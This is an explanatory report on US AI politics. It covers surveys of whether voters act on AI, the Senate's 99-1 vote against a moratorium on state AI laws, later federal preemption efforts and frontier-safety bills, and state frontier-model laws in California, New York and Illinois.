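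A legislator reading an AI poll needs to know what share of people on each side would switch their vote over the issue. Polls almost never report this. Pollsters can ask people directly, but the answers are hard to trust.

### What people say they would do

Toscano and Stone tried to find out whether people vote on AI by surveying almost 6,200 Americans. They used a national sample and larger local samples in five Republican-leaning states (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) and in Michigan, a swing state. The Institute for Family Studies, which ran the survey, had already warned publicly against preemption, though its researchers say they worked to keep the wording neutral.

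Each respondent read about one hypothetical candidate for their district in 2026. The researchers randomly made the candidate a Democrat or a Republican and gave the candidate one of three positions:

- making AI companies liable for harms to children;
- limiting the power of states to regulate AI;
- speeding up permits for power generation for AI data centres.

Respondents then said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. The researchers subtracted the share who said "less likely" from the share who said "more likely".

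Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties, including with their own voters. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates badly in the 17 states where Donald Trump did best in 2024, among both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning voters. It did not do similar damage to Republicans elsewhere, and in the most Democratic states, Republican-leaning voters preferred a Republican who supported it. Supporting faster permits for power plants put off Democratic voters but made little difference to Republican voters.

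Toscano and Stone point out that red states send Republicans to Congress most reliably and that a primary challenge from the right may be most dangerous there, so the red-state finding matters a good deal if it is right. But the researchers added the split by type of state after noticing that Republicans in their local samples differed from Republicans elsewhere, and a pattern found that way needs to be tested on new data. Michigan also doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because Republican-leaning voters there were among the most hostile to preemption even though it is not a red state.

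Randomisation makes the comparison between positions fairly trustworthy, because people who call themselves "more likely" to support almost any candidate will do so whichever position they read, and the habit cancels out. Randomisation can't show how many votes would move, and Toscano and Stone themselves say readers should take the reports of vote-shifting "with a grain of salt". Yet they conclude much more confidently that Americans will vote for candidates who agree with them on AI.

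Stated intentions tend to exaggerate how much an issue will change votes, for several reasons. The survey tells people where a candidate stands on preemption, which most voters never learn about their own candidates. It presents that position alone, whereas a real candidate also has a party, a record and a position on grocery prices, and respondents see no opposing advertisements. Someone who is "less likely" to support a candidate may still be nearly certain to do so, and a committed Democrat can say the same about a Republican she would never have voted for. Respondents also face no consequences for what they tell a pollster.

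### A speech and a petition

Researchers have measured the gap between what people say and do about AI, using petitions instead of votes. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024. They preregistered the experiment, filing their plan publicly before collecting the data. Almost 43 per cent of respondents said they would sign one of three petitions on AI and automation. About 3 per cent went on to sign one on Change.org, or about one signature for every fourteen people who said they would sign. Inconvenience probably explains some of the drop, since the polling company made the researchers leave the link until the end of the survey.

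The experiment's main purpose was to see what happens when politicians start talking about AI. About 3,300 respondents read nothing. The rest read one of three statements by a fictitious politician:

- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
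- The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing. They then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and chose either a petition that matched one of the three statements or no petition.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene, all countries | Wants politicians to intervene, US | Willing to sign a petition, all countries | Willing to sign a petition, US |
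|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −5.7 | −3.0 | −5.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +2.8* | −3.5 | −5.1 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +6.3 | +0.8* | +2.4* |

*Change in percentage points compared with people who read no statement. An asterisk marks an effect that is not statistically significant.*

The statements changed what people wanted from government, mostly in the expected direction. But none made people significantly more willing to sign a petition, and two made them less willing. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, and suggest that this helps explain why politicians have been slow to take up the issue. Parties usually look for issues that divide people, but these statements tended to weaken the views readers already held.

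That conclusion is too broad for the American results. A candidate campaigning for regulation would sound most like the pessimistic statement, which did not measurably reduce mobilisation. The US estimate is a gain of 2.4 points, with a margin of error from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 6. The experiment therefore can't rule out a gain of 5 or 6 points, which would be well worth having in a campaign.

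The hopeful and balanced statements were the ones that discouraged people from signing the pessimistic petition, reducing willingness in the United States by 5.2 and 4.4 points respectively. Tiredness from the comprehension questions can't be the whole explanation, because readers of the pessimistic statement had to answer them too. If the result carries over to real politics, a company that wants a quiet public would do better to acknowledge the risks and promise a sensible balance than to attack its critics. However, the balanced statement also raised American support for constraints on big technology companies by 5.6 points, more than either of the other two did.

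The German and Italian estimates are in the same direction but smaller, and neither country's fall in willingness to sign is statistically significant on its own. The differences between countries are also not significant, so the results don't justify treating Americans as a special case.

All of these figures have limitations. The researchers couldn't match actual signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows effects on intentions. The statements were about jobs and didn't address the safety of frontier models. Respondents read a single text from a politician without a party, which is very different from experiencing a campaign. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of them again around two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. The main survey also took place in 2024, before most of the recent growth in public unease about AI.

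### Is it wise to make voters care?

People who want frontier developers regulated disagree about whether to make AI a bigger issue. In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues that they should mostly avoid doing so, because once an aspect of AI becomes a leading political issue, policy on it follows the public mood rather than the merits.

He argues first that AI's effects are hard to see. Its benefits are spread thinly through the economy, so few people will credit AI with them, while everyone can see a local round of layoffs. Some of the most serious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, may give the public no warning before something goes badly wrong. Voters will therefore know that AI is important without knowing quite why, and will blame it for whatever is already bothering them, such as a rise in unemployment that has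 some other cause.

Politicians will attach AI to causes they already have. Leicht's examples are Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of corporate power who came to support a pause in AI development, and Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of big technology companies who turned against the AI labs. How far they get will depend on the economy and the appeal of their wider politics. The Blue Rose report illustrates this, since it presented AI as part of an affordability crisis and tested which messages would help Democrats.

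Leicht worries that frontier safety needs precise rules and that crude ones can backfire. Heavy-handed limits on releasing models, for instance, might push developers to use their best systems only inside the company, where the public has less influence over them. He accepts that publicity is good at stopping proposals. Opponents of the moratorium only had to agree that they disliked it, and they agreed on little else. Writing a law requires agreement on what it should contain, and he expects the coalition to split over that.

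He would therefore keep frontier safety out of campaigns until at least the next presidential election and let technical experts, companies and legislators work out a compromise. On issues that will inevitably get attention, as he thinks jobs will, he advises preparing good policies before politicians start looking for them. He admits that this delays the public's say and that the democratic objection troubles him deeply, but he argues that representatives are entitled to attempt a solution first and let voters judge it afterwards.

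The case for making AI more salient to voters is that the companies' lobbyists work whether or not the public is watching, and voters have no equivalent. Voters can't sit in on a committee's drafting sessions. They can only threaten to vote a legislator out, which works only on issues they notice. On other issues, if Culpepper is right about quiet politics, legislators will defer to the companies' experts. A compromise reached quietly may well be precise, but its terms could favour the industry.

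In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier discuss President Trump's December 2025 order directing his administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold funds from them. The industry wanted the order, but polling suggests most voters did not. Sanders and Schneier urge candidates of either party to campaign against the harms of AI, and organisers to build on local fights over data centres. The order shows the industry winning against public opinion, but it is weaker evidence that more public attention would have stopped it, because Trump can't run for president again and voters could punish the order only by voting against other Republicans.

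Leicht argues that the prospect of public anger should persuade companies to negotiate, because a company that blocks every compromise invites a populist campaign and worse laws later. This is his reply to the objection that companies will spend heavily to avoid any regulation. He also thinks supporters of regulation have enough money and enough allies in Washington to bargain without a mass movement.

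Much of this depends on whether the companies believe the threat. If AI stays below 1 per cent in Gallup's polls and 6 per cent among congressional staff, a lobbyist can reasonably bet that the anger will never come. Leicht's strategy needs somebody to make that anger look likely, so it relies on the campaigners he criticises. The volatility he describes is also a problem for highly salient issues, and AI was far from being one in 2026. At these levels the case for more public attention seems stronger, though his warning would matter more if AI ever ranked alongside inflation or immigration.

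*AI risk communication for public mobilization* describes a test of messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple it, came last in every demographic group. The strongest local opposition has been to data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters didn't want one in their community. A successful campaign to make people vote on AI could therefore produce laws on children's chatbots and electricity bills, and leave the rules for frontier models to the few people who would have written them anyway.

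## Why did the Senate vote 99 to 1 to keep state AI laws, and what happened next?

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to keep state AI laws, a position most Americans favour, though few choose a candidate because of AI. Events in the weeks before the vote suggest that the contest was much closer than the margin, and that a few Republican senators probably decided it. Supporters of regulation still often cite the margin as proof that politicians fear the public on AI. Republican leaders have since tried several times to override state AI laws.

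### A ban inside a budget bill

On May 11, 2025, Republican staff on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published their part of a tax and spending bill that was President Trump's main legislative project of the year. It included the moratorium, which would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The wording went far beyond frontier developers and would also have covered, for example, a state's limits on the software employers use to screen job applicants.

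The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22. By then, IAPP reported, its drafters had exempted state laws with criminal penalties from the moratorium and limited it to AI in interstate commerce. Members voted on the bill as a whole, so the result is poor evidence of what they thought about AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later said she wouldn't accept a final version that included the moratorium.

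Republicans put the moratorium in this bill because the Senate could pass it through budget reconciliation. They held 53 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Reconciliation bills deal with taxes, spending and debt, and debate on them has a time limit, so a simple majority can pass them. But the Byrd Rule restricts provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. A ban on enforcing state laws, which neither raises nor spends money, looked like an obvious violation.

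Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, got around the Byrd Rule by making the moratorium a condition of federal funding. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported in June that states would have to comply with the moratorium to receive funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, concluded that this version complied with the Byrd Rule, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

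The two sides disagreed about how much money was at stake. The consultancy FGS Global (2025) described the condition as applying to $500 million in new federal funding. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that it put the program's whole $42 billion at risk. A state could probably afford to give up its share of the smaller sum, but few governors would have wanted to risk losing their share of the larger one.

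### An odd coalition and a one-day deal

By late June, 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and state legislators from all 50 states had opposed the moratorium. Quinlan (2025) later wrote in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that more than 260 of those legislators had called it "reckless". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell lists opponents from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. On June 18, she held a public discussion with a Republican colleague, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, and the attorneys general of both their states.

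Passing the moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise on the last weekend of June. It cut the ban to five years, kept the link to broadband money, and exempted some state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. One was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops AI tools from copying an artist's voice without consent. Nashville's country music industry had championed that law, PBS reported.

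The compromise lasted less than a day. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that it would still have barred states from imposing burdens on the use of AI, and that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology-policy group, warned that companies could use this restriction to challenge state laws in court. Cantwell said the deal did nothing for children or consumers and gave AI and social media companies new protection against lawsuits. Blackburn abandoned it on Monday evening and joined Cantwell, the Democrat Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether.

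The Senate was by then in a "vote-a-rama", the stage near the end of a reconciliation bill when debate time has run out but senators can still offer amendments. They vote on one after another with hardly any discussion. This vote-a-rama lasted 27 hours. The senators reached Blackburn's amendment at about 4:30 in the morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie.

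### How close was it really?

Cruz voted to remove his own measure. He had withdrawn the compromise and urged his colleagues to take the moratorium out of the bill, so senators who wanted to preempt state laws had nothing left to gain by voting to keep it. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* cites The Hill for his acknowledgment that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter".

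Cruz and at least one other supporter of preemption were among the 99. In May, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had told Fortune (2025) that the country couldn't have "a patchwork of 50 states" and that the Constitution gave interstate commerce to the federal government. Six weeks later he voted to keep the state laws. Other supporters of preemption probably did the same, but we can't identify them from such a lopsided vote.

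A rough count suggests the contest was closer than the final vote. Democrats and the independents allied with them held 47 seats, and removing the moratorium took 51 votes if every senator voted, so opponents needed four Republicans. Andrews reports that exactly four Republican senators, including Blackburn, had spoken out against the provision from the start of the Senate debate. If the other three had held firm while Blackburn stuck to her compromise, the amendment would have failed on a 50–50 tie.

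The count relies on public statements, and some Republicans who kept quiet may also have been ready to vote against the moratorium. Cruz, who had an incentive to say so, insisted that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Even by an opponent's count, the two sides were within a vote or two of each other, so a five-year ban on many state AI laws came close to passing despite the polls.

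### What moved the senators

The people involved mostly gave reasons that had little to do with voters at large. In a statement printed in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), Blackburn said the compromise was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection. She warned that technology companies could use it to "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Cruz blamed the collapse on "outside interests" and said those who hated the moratorium included China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and a teachers' union leader.

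That is what we would expect if organised groups had decided the matter. Blackburn's compromise protected laws that child-safety campaigners and musicians cared about. She changed sides when she heard that it didn't do enough for the people she wanted to protect. These groups had much less money than Microsoft or Meta, but they had a sympathetic senator whose vote may have been decisive.

The defence of state powers explains the position of the governors and attorneys general, whose own authority was under threat, much better than it explains Blackburn's. She objected to preemption without a federal replacement, saying that states should keep their laws until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. By March 2026 she was one of the Senate Republicans promoting a national framework that would override state laws, according to Biometric Update. Moreno's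 vote is no better evidence of support for state powers, since he had argued the opposite in May.

Fear of voters is the hardest motive to assess. Senators could have known that the moratorium went against public opinion. In April 2025, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 58 per cent of Americans, including 66 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, written after the vote, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues claimed only that the senators' decision matched public opinion, whatever had motivated it. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, went further. She told Gross (2025), in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*, that the margin reflected how unpopular unregulated AI was with voters and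 legislators in both parties.

Blackburn, Cantwell and Cruz didn't cite polls when they explained the result. Polls may still have influenced them, because politicians prefer to talk about principles. But even a year later, very few people named AI when Gallup asked about the country's biggest problem, so few senators can have expected to lose a seat over state AI laws themselves. Children's safety online was a more plausible electoral worry, and Blackburn had built her reputation on it. She announced a campaign for governor of Tennessee five weeks after the vote.

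Tillis, the one senator who voted to keep the moratorium, had announced two days earlier that he wouldn't run again. His vote is consistent with the idea that electoral pressure drove the result, since he no longer had to worry about voters. But Mitch McConnell of Kentucky was also retiring and voted with everyone else, and two senators are too few to settle the question.

Cruz's remark about colleagues who preferred not to vote may be the best evidence that voters mattered. In the House, the moratorium was a small part of an enormous bill, and members could plausibly tell an angry parent that they had voted for tax cuts. Blackburn's amendment would have put each senator on record on one subject, making the decision traceable, in Arnold's terms. The amendment's official title, given in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), refers only to striking a section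 "relating to support for artificial intelligence". Few voters would have understood that, but campaign groups would have been willing to explain it. By giving up, Cruz spared senators a choice between keeping the ban, which risked an advertisement about children and chatbots, and voting against it, which risked annoying the White House and large technology companies.

The 99 to 1 vote came after the outcome was already settled. Organised groups and one well-placed senator had probably defeated the compromise, and voters had mainly made the moratorium awkward to defend in public.

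### A second try, in the defence bill

Supporters of preemption kept pursuing it after the 99 to 1 vote. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chaired the House committee where the moratorium began, immediately said he would keep working for it. Later that July, the administration proposed in its AI Action Plan to deny some broadband funding to states with "burdensome" AI laws.

In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said Republican leaders were looking to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Trump endorsed the idea the next day. He called for "one Federal Standard", warned that China would otherwise catch up, and told Congress to pass the standard in the defence bill or a separate one, Quinlan reported.

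The defence bill was attractive for the same reason as the budget bill: Congress passes one every year, and members rarely vote against soldiers' pay to remove a single clause they dislike. A separate preemption bill would have needed 60 Senate votes and a public debate on its own merits. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan that nobody could argue the provision had anything to do with defence. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "a poison pill", meaning it could cause the whole bill to fail. Congress passed the defence bill in December without the provision.

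Republican leaders probably did not read the July vote as a warning from the public, since they tried again within five months. Their choice of a defence bill suggests that they expected few people to notice a clause in a long bill and the opposition to come from organised groups again.

### The president acts without Congress

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That part was what remained of a state's BEAD allocation after it had paid to build networks. The order revived the funding condition that the Senate had removed in July.

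Alan Butler, who directs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order could still make those laws expensive to defend and leave a state unsure whether it would get its money.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national standard, which did not have the force of law. It argued that states should not regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", or penalise developers when other people use their models to break the law. It also said that Congress should leave general child-protection laws alone, which suggests that the White House had learned from Blackburn's reversal.

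On July 1, exactly a year after the Senate vote, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. The commission's theory was that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Courts decide whether a state law is preempted, and EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law.

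The administration's most visible success came in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act placed duties on companies that use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notifying people. According to EPIC, the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

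The lawsuits weren't the only reason Colorado rewrote its law. Polis had expressed doubts about the original when he signed it, and legislators had postponed it in 2025, before the executive order. Colorado's experience still shows that a lawsuit can lead a state to change a law without a verdict, because a state that already doubts its law may prefer rewriting it to defending it. However, the Colorado act was not a frontier-model law, and a state more committed to its law might well fight the suit.

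### A trade: federal rules for state silence

Earlier efforts would have taken power from the states and put little or nothing in its place. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with two more sponsors from each party. The draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but it would also place federal duties on frontier developers.

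The draft bill described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, permanent by law, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The center's standards would have been voluntary.

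Under the bill, states could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, but they would lose their laws on how companies build it, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although the draft did not distinguish this from preempting them. In a Q&A, the office compared the arrangement to the Clean Air Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). State attorneys general would help enforce a single federal standard, and could still enforce it if a president chose not to.

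The AI Policy Institute's figures suggest that two-thirds of likely voters would accept roughly this kind of bargain, in which state rules last until Congress acts. Safety groups rejected it anyway. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that turned state protections from a minimum into a maximum. His group had already launched advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), legal researcher Charlie Bullock called the federal half of the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI that anyone had proposed, but thought the breadth of the draft's preemption made it harmful on balance.

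The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft, and on July 23 they introduced the parts on frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its override was much narrower. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could not place new duties on developers in three areas:

- disclosure of catastrophic risks from frontier models;
- outside audits and verification;
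- reporting of safety incidents.

General laws, rules on how people use AI, and protections for minors would all survive. The summary still named the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets.

The bill also offered more in return. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private organisation to assess their safety measures continuously, with access to unredacted records. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend development or use of a model, even inside the company. A provisional suspension would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the developer could challenge either. Ignoring an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

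The July bill was harsher on the states than the June draft in one respect, because its override had no end date, while the draft's would have expired after three years. ARI, Carson's group, also pointed out that the override would begin immediately, while the market in private safety assessors would take years to develop. Until then, developers could have been free of the state duties without yet facing the main federal check.

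### From ceiling to floor

Congress did not vote on the bill that summer or autumn. As incidents involving AI agents multiplied in September, Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that legislators were busy with other things. The Senate did not return from its August recess until September 14. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, while the Republican senators John Kennedy and Josh Hawley had a "kill switch" bill and a safety bill. None of these proposals was advancing, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

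In October, some Democrats worried that Republicans would rush through their own bill between the November election and the new Congress. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) mentions two candidates, the FRONTIER Act and a reported bill by Senate majority leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar that seemed far from agreement. Anthropic was also circulating a draft, which Hashim judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026).

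After Democrats won the House, Trahan changed the terms of the trade. On November 19 she released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with what she called "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. As a hypothetical example, if federal law gave developers three days to report an incident, it would override a state law that allowed a week but not one that required a report within a day.

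It would be harder to decide whether a state law was more protective if it required stricter audits than federal law but exempted more companies. If courts had to decide, developers could challenge one state law after another, much as critics of the Blackburn–Cruz compromise had feared.

The new House majority is a better explanation than the advertisements in Massachusetts, because from January the House could pass a bill without Obernolte's party. The timing also counts against the advertisements, since Trahan represents a safely Democratic district and made her biggest concession after the election, when her constituents would not vote on her again for two years. Voters did create the new majority, though most were probably thinking about something other than state AI laws.

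Two stronger bills appeared at about the same time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who checks the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
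| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No release without government approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for a model's unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Eighteen months earlier, the House had voted to suspend nearly all state AI laws for a decade. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills, said hers "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

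None of the bills had passed either chamber by early December 2026. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the power to halt a dangerous model would begin almost immediately. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Why blocking has been easier

Opponents of preemption have kept it out of two bills that Congress was almost certain to pass, and the proposal has shrunk from a ban on nearly all state AI laws to a minimum standard. They needed every Democrat and about four Republicans in one chamber to stop the moratorium. Enacting a frontier-model bill would require a House majority, 60 Senate votes and the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to override state AI laws.

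The coalition that defended state AI laws is also less useful for winning federal oversight of frontier models, as Leicht warned. Musicians wanted to protect their voices and governors their powers, and neither goal requires a federal regulator to inspect those models. Carson and Trahan both want strict rules for frontier developers, but they spent the summer of 2026 fighting over who should write them.

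Preemption was also the main thing that supporters of federal rules could offer the industry. A company facing different laws in California, New York and Illinois might accept a demanding federal law if it replaced them. If the federal law only sets a floor, the company has to follow both federal and state rules, so its lobbyists have less reason to help pass the bill. In late November, the Computer & Communications Industry Association was still arguing for a single national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had led the original FRONTIER Act but had not formally joined the revised one, though Trahan said they were still talking.

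A serious AI accident or a president who wanted a federal law could change how many members of Congress would vote for one. Until that happens, the only American statutes written specifically for frontier developers will be state laws.

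## What have state legislators required of frontier AI developers?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. From 2028, Illinois will also require them to hire outside auditors. None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety or lets a state block a model because it is dangerous. Legislators in California and New York had passed stricter bills, but California's governor vetoed one and New York's governor agreed to sign the other only if the legislature rewrote it.

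### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A leading AI chip of the time could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, 100,000 of these chips would have crossed the operations threshold in about 12 days, but only a handful of companies could afford computing on that scale.

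Developers of these models would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down completely. The attorney general could have sought fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For the cheapest model covered, the maximum first fine would have been about $10 million.

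*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-model bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that SB 1047 also put duties on auditors and on companies that provide computing power. It describes the shutdown requirement, often called a "kill switch", as one of the bill's most controversial parts.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should deal with severe risks from frontier models. Meta had a particular reason to worry about liability because it let outsiders download and modify its models.

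Anthropic instead asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency and to limit the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and he largely agreed. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who owned a frontier developer, supported the bill.

The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. In August, after a summer of lobbying, the Assembly passed it by about three to one, and nine senators voted against the amended version. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

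### A second bill, built around a report

Newsom thought SB 1047 was too stringent and one-size-fits-all, according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*, and he asked a group of AI researchers to propose an alternative. One of the group's leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. But Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who had supported the bill, was one of the reviewers of the group's draft.

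*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, emphasised transparency. CSIS notes that it also proposed having independent experts evaluate models.

Wiener already had a narrower bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In July 2025 he added transparency requirements for frontier developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). He also added a duty to retain an outside evaluator, but the legislature removed it before the final vote, and developers now only have to disclose whether they used one. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The governor's own experts had favoured outside evaluation, so their advice doesn't explain the removal.

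This time Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom decided on it. OpenAI asked him to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. Andreessen Horowitz continued to argue that states shouldn't regulate how companies develop models.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the biggest developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects some employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The law leaves out the vetoed bill's requirements for a kill switch and audits, and its general duty to take reasonable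 care.

### New York passes one law and enacts another

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its Assembly sponsor was Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. The act would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Like SB 1047, it applied to models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

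Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on the bill until December. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained in a memorandum that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She approved the bill, but the law firm Davis Polk describes "chapter amendments" as a condition of her approval. Under this procedure, a New York governor agrees on changes with legislative leaders and signs the original bill, and the legislature passes the changes afterwards.

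Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and its amendments on March 27, 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the amendments replaced much of the act's text with California's. They also removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent, to $1 million and $3 million. Andrews writes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed version while calling for a federal law.

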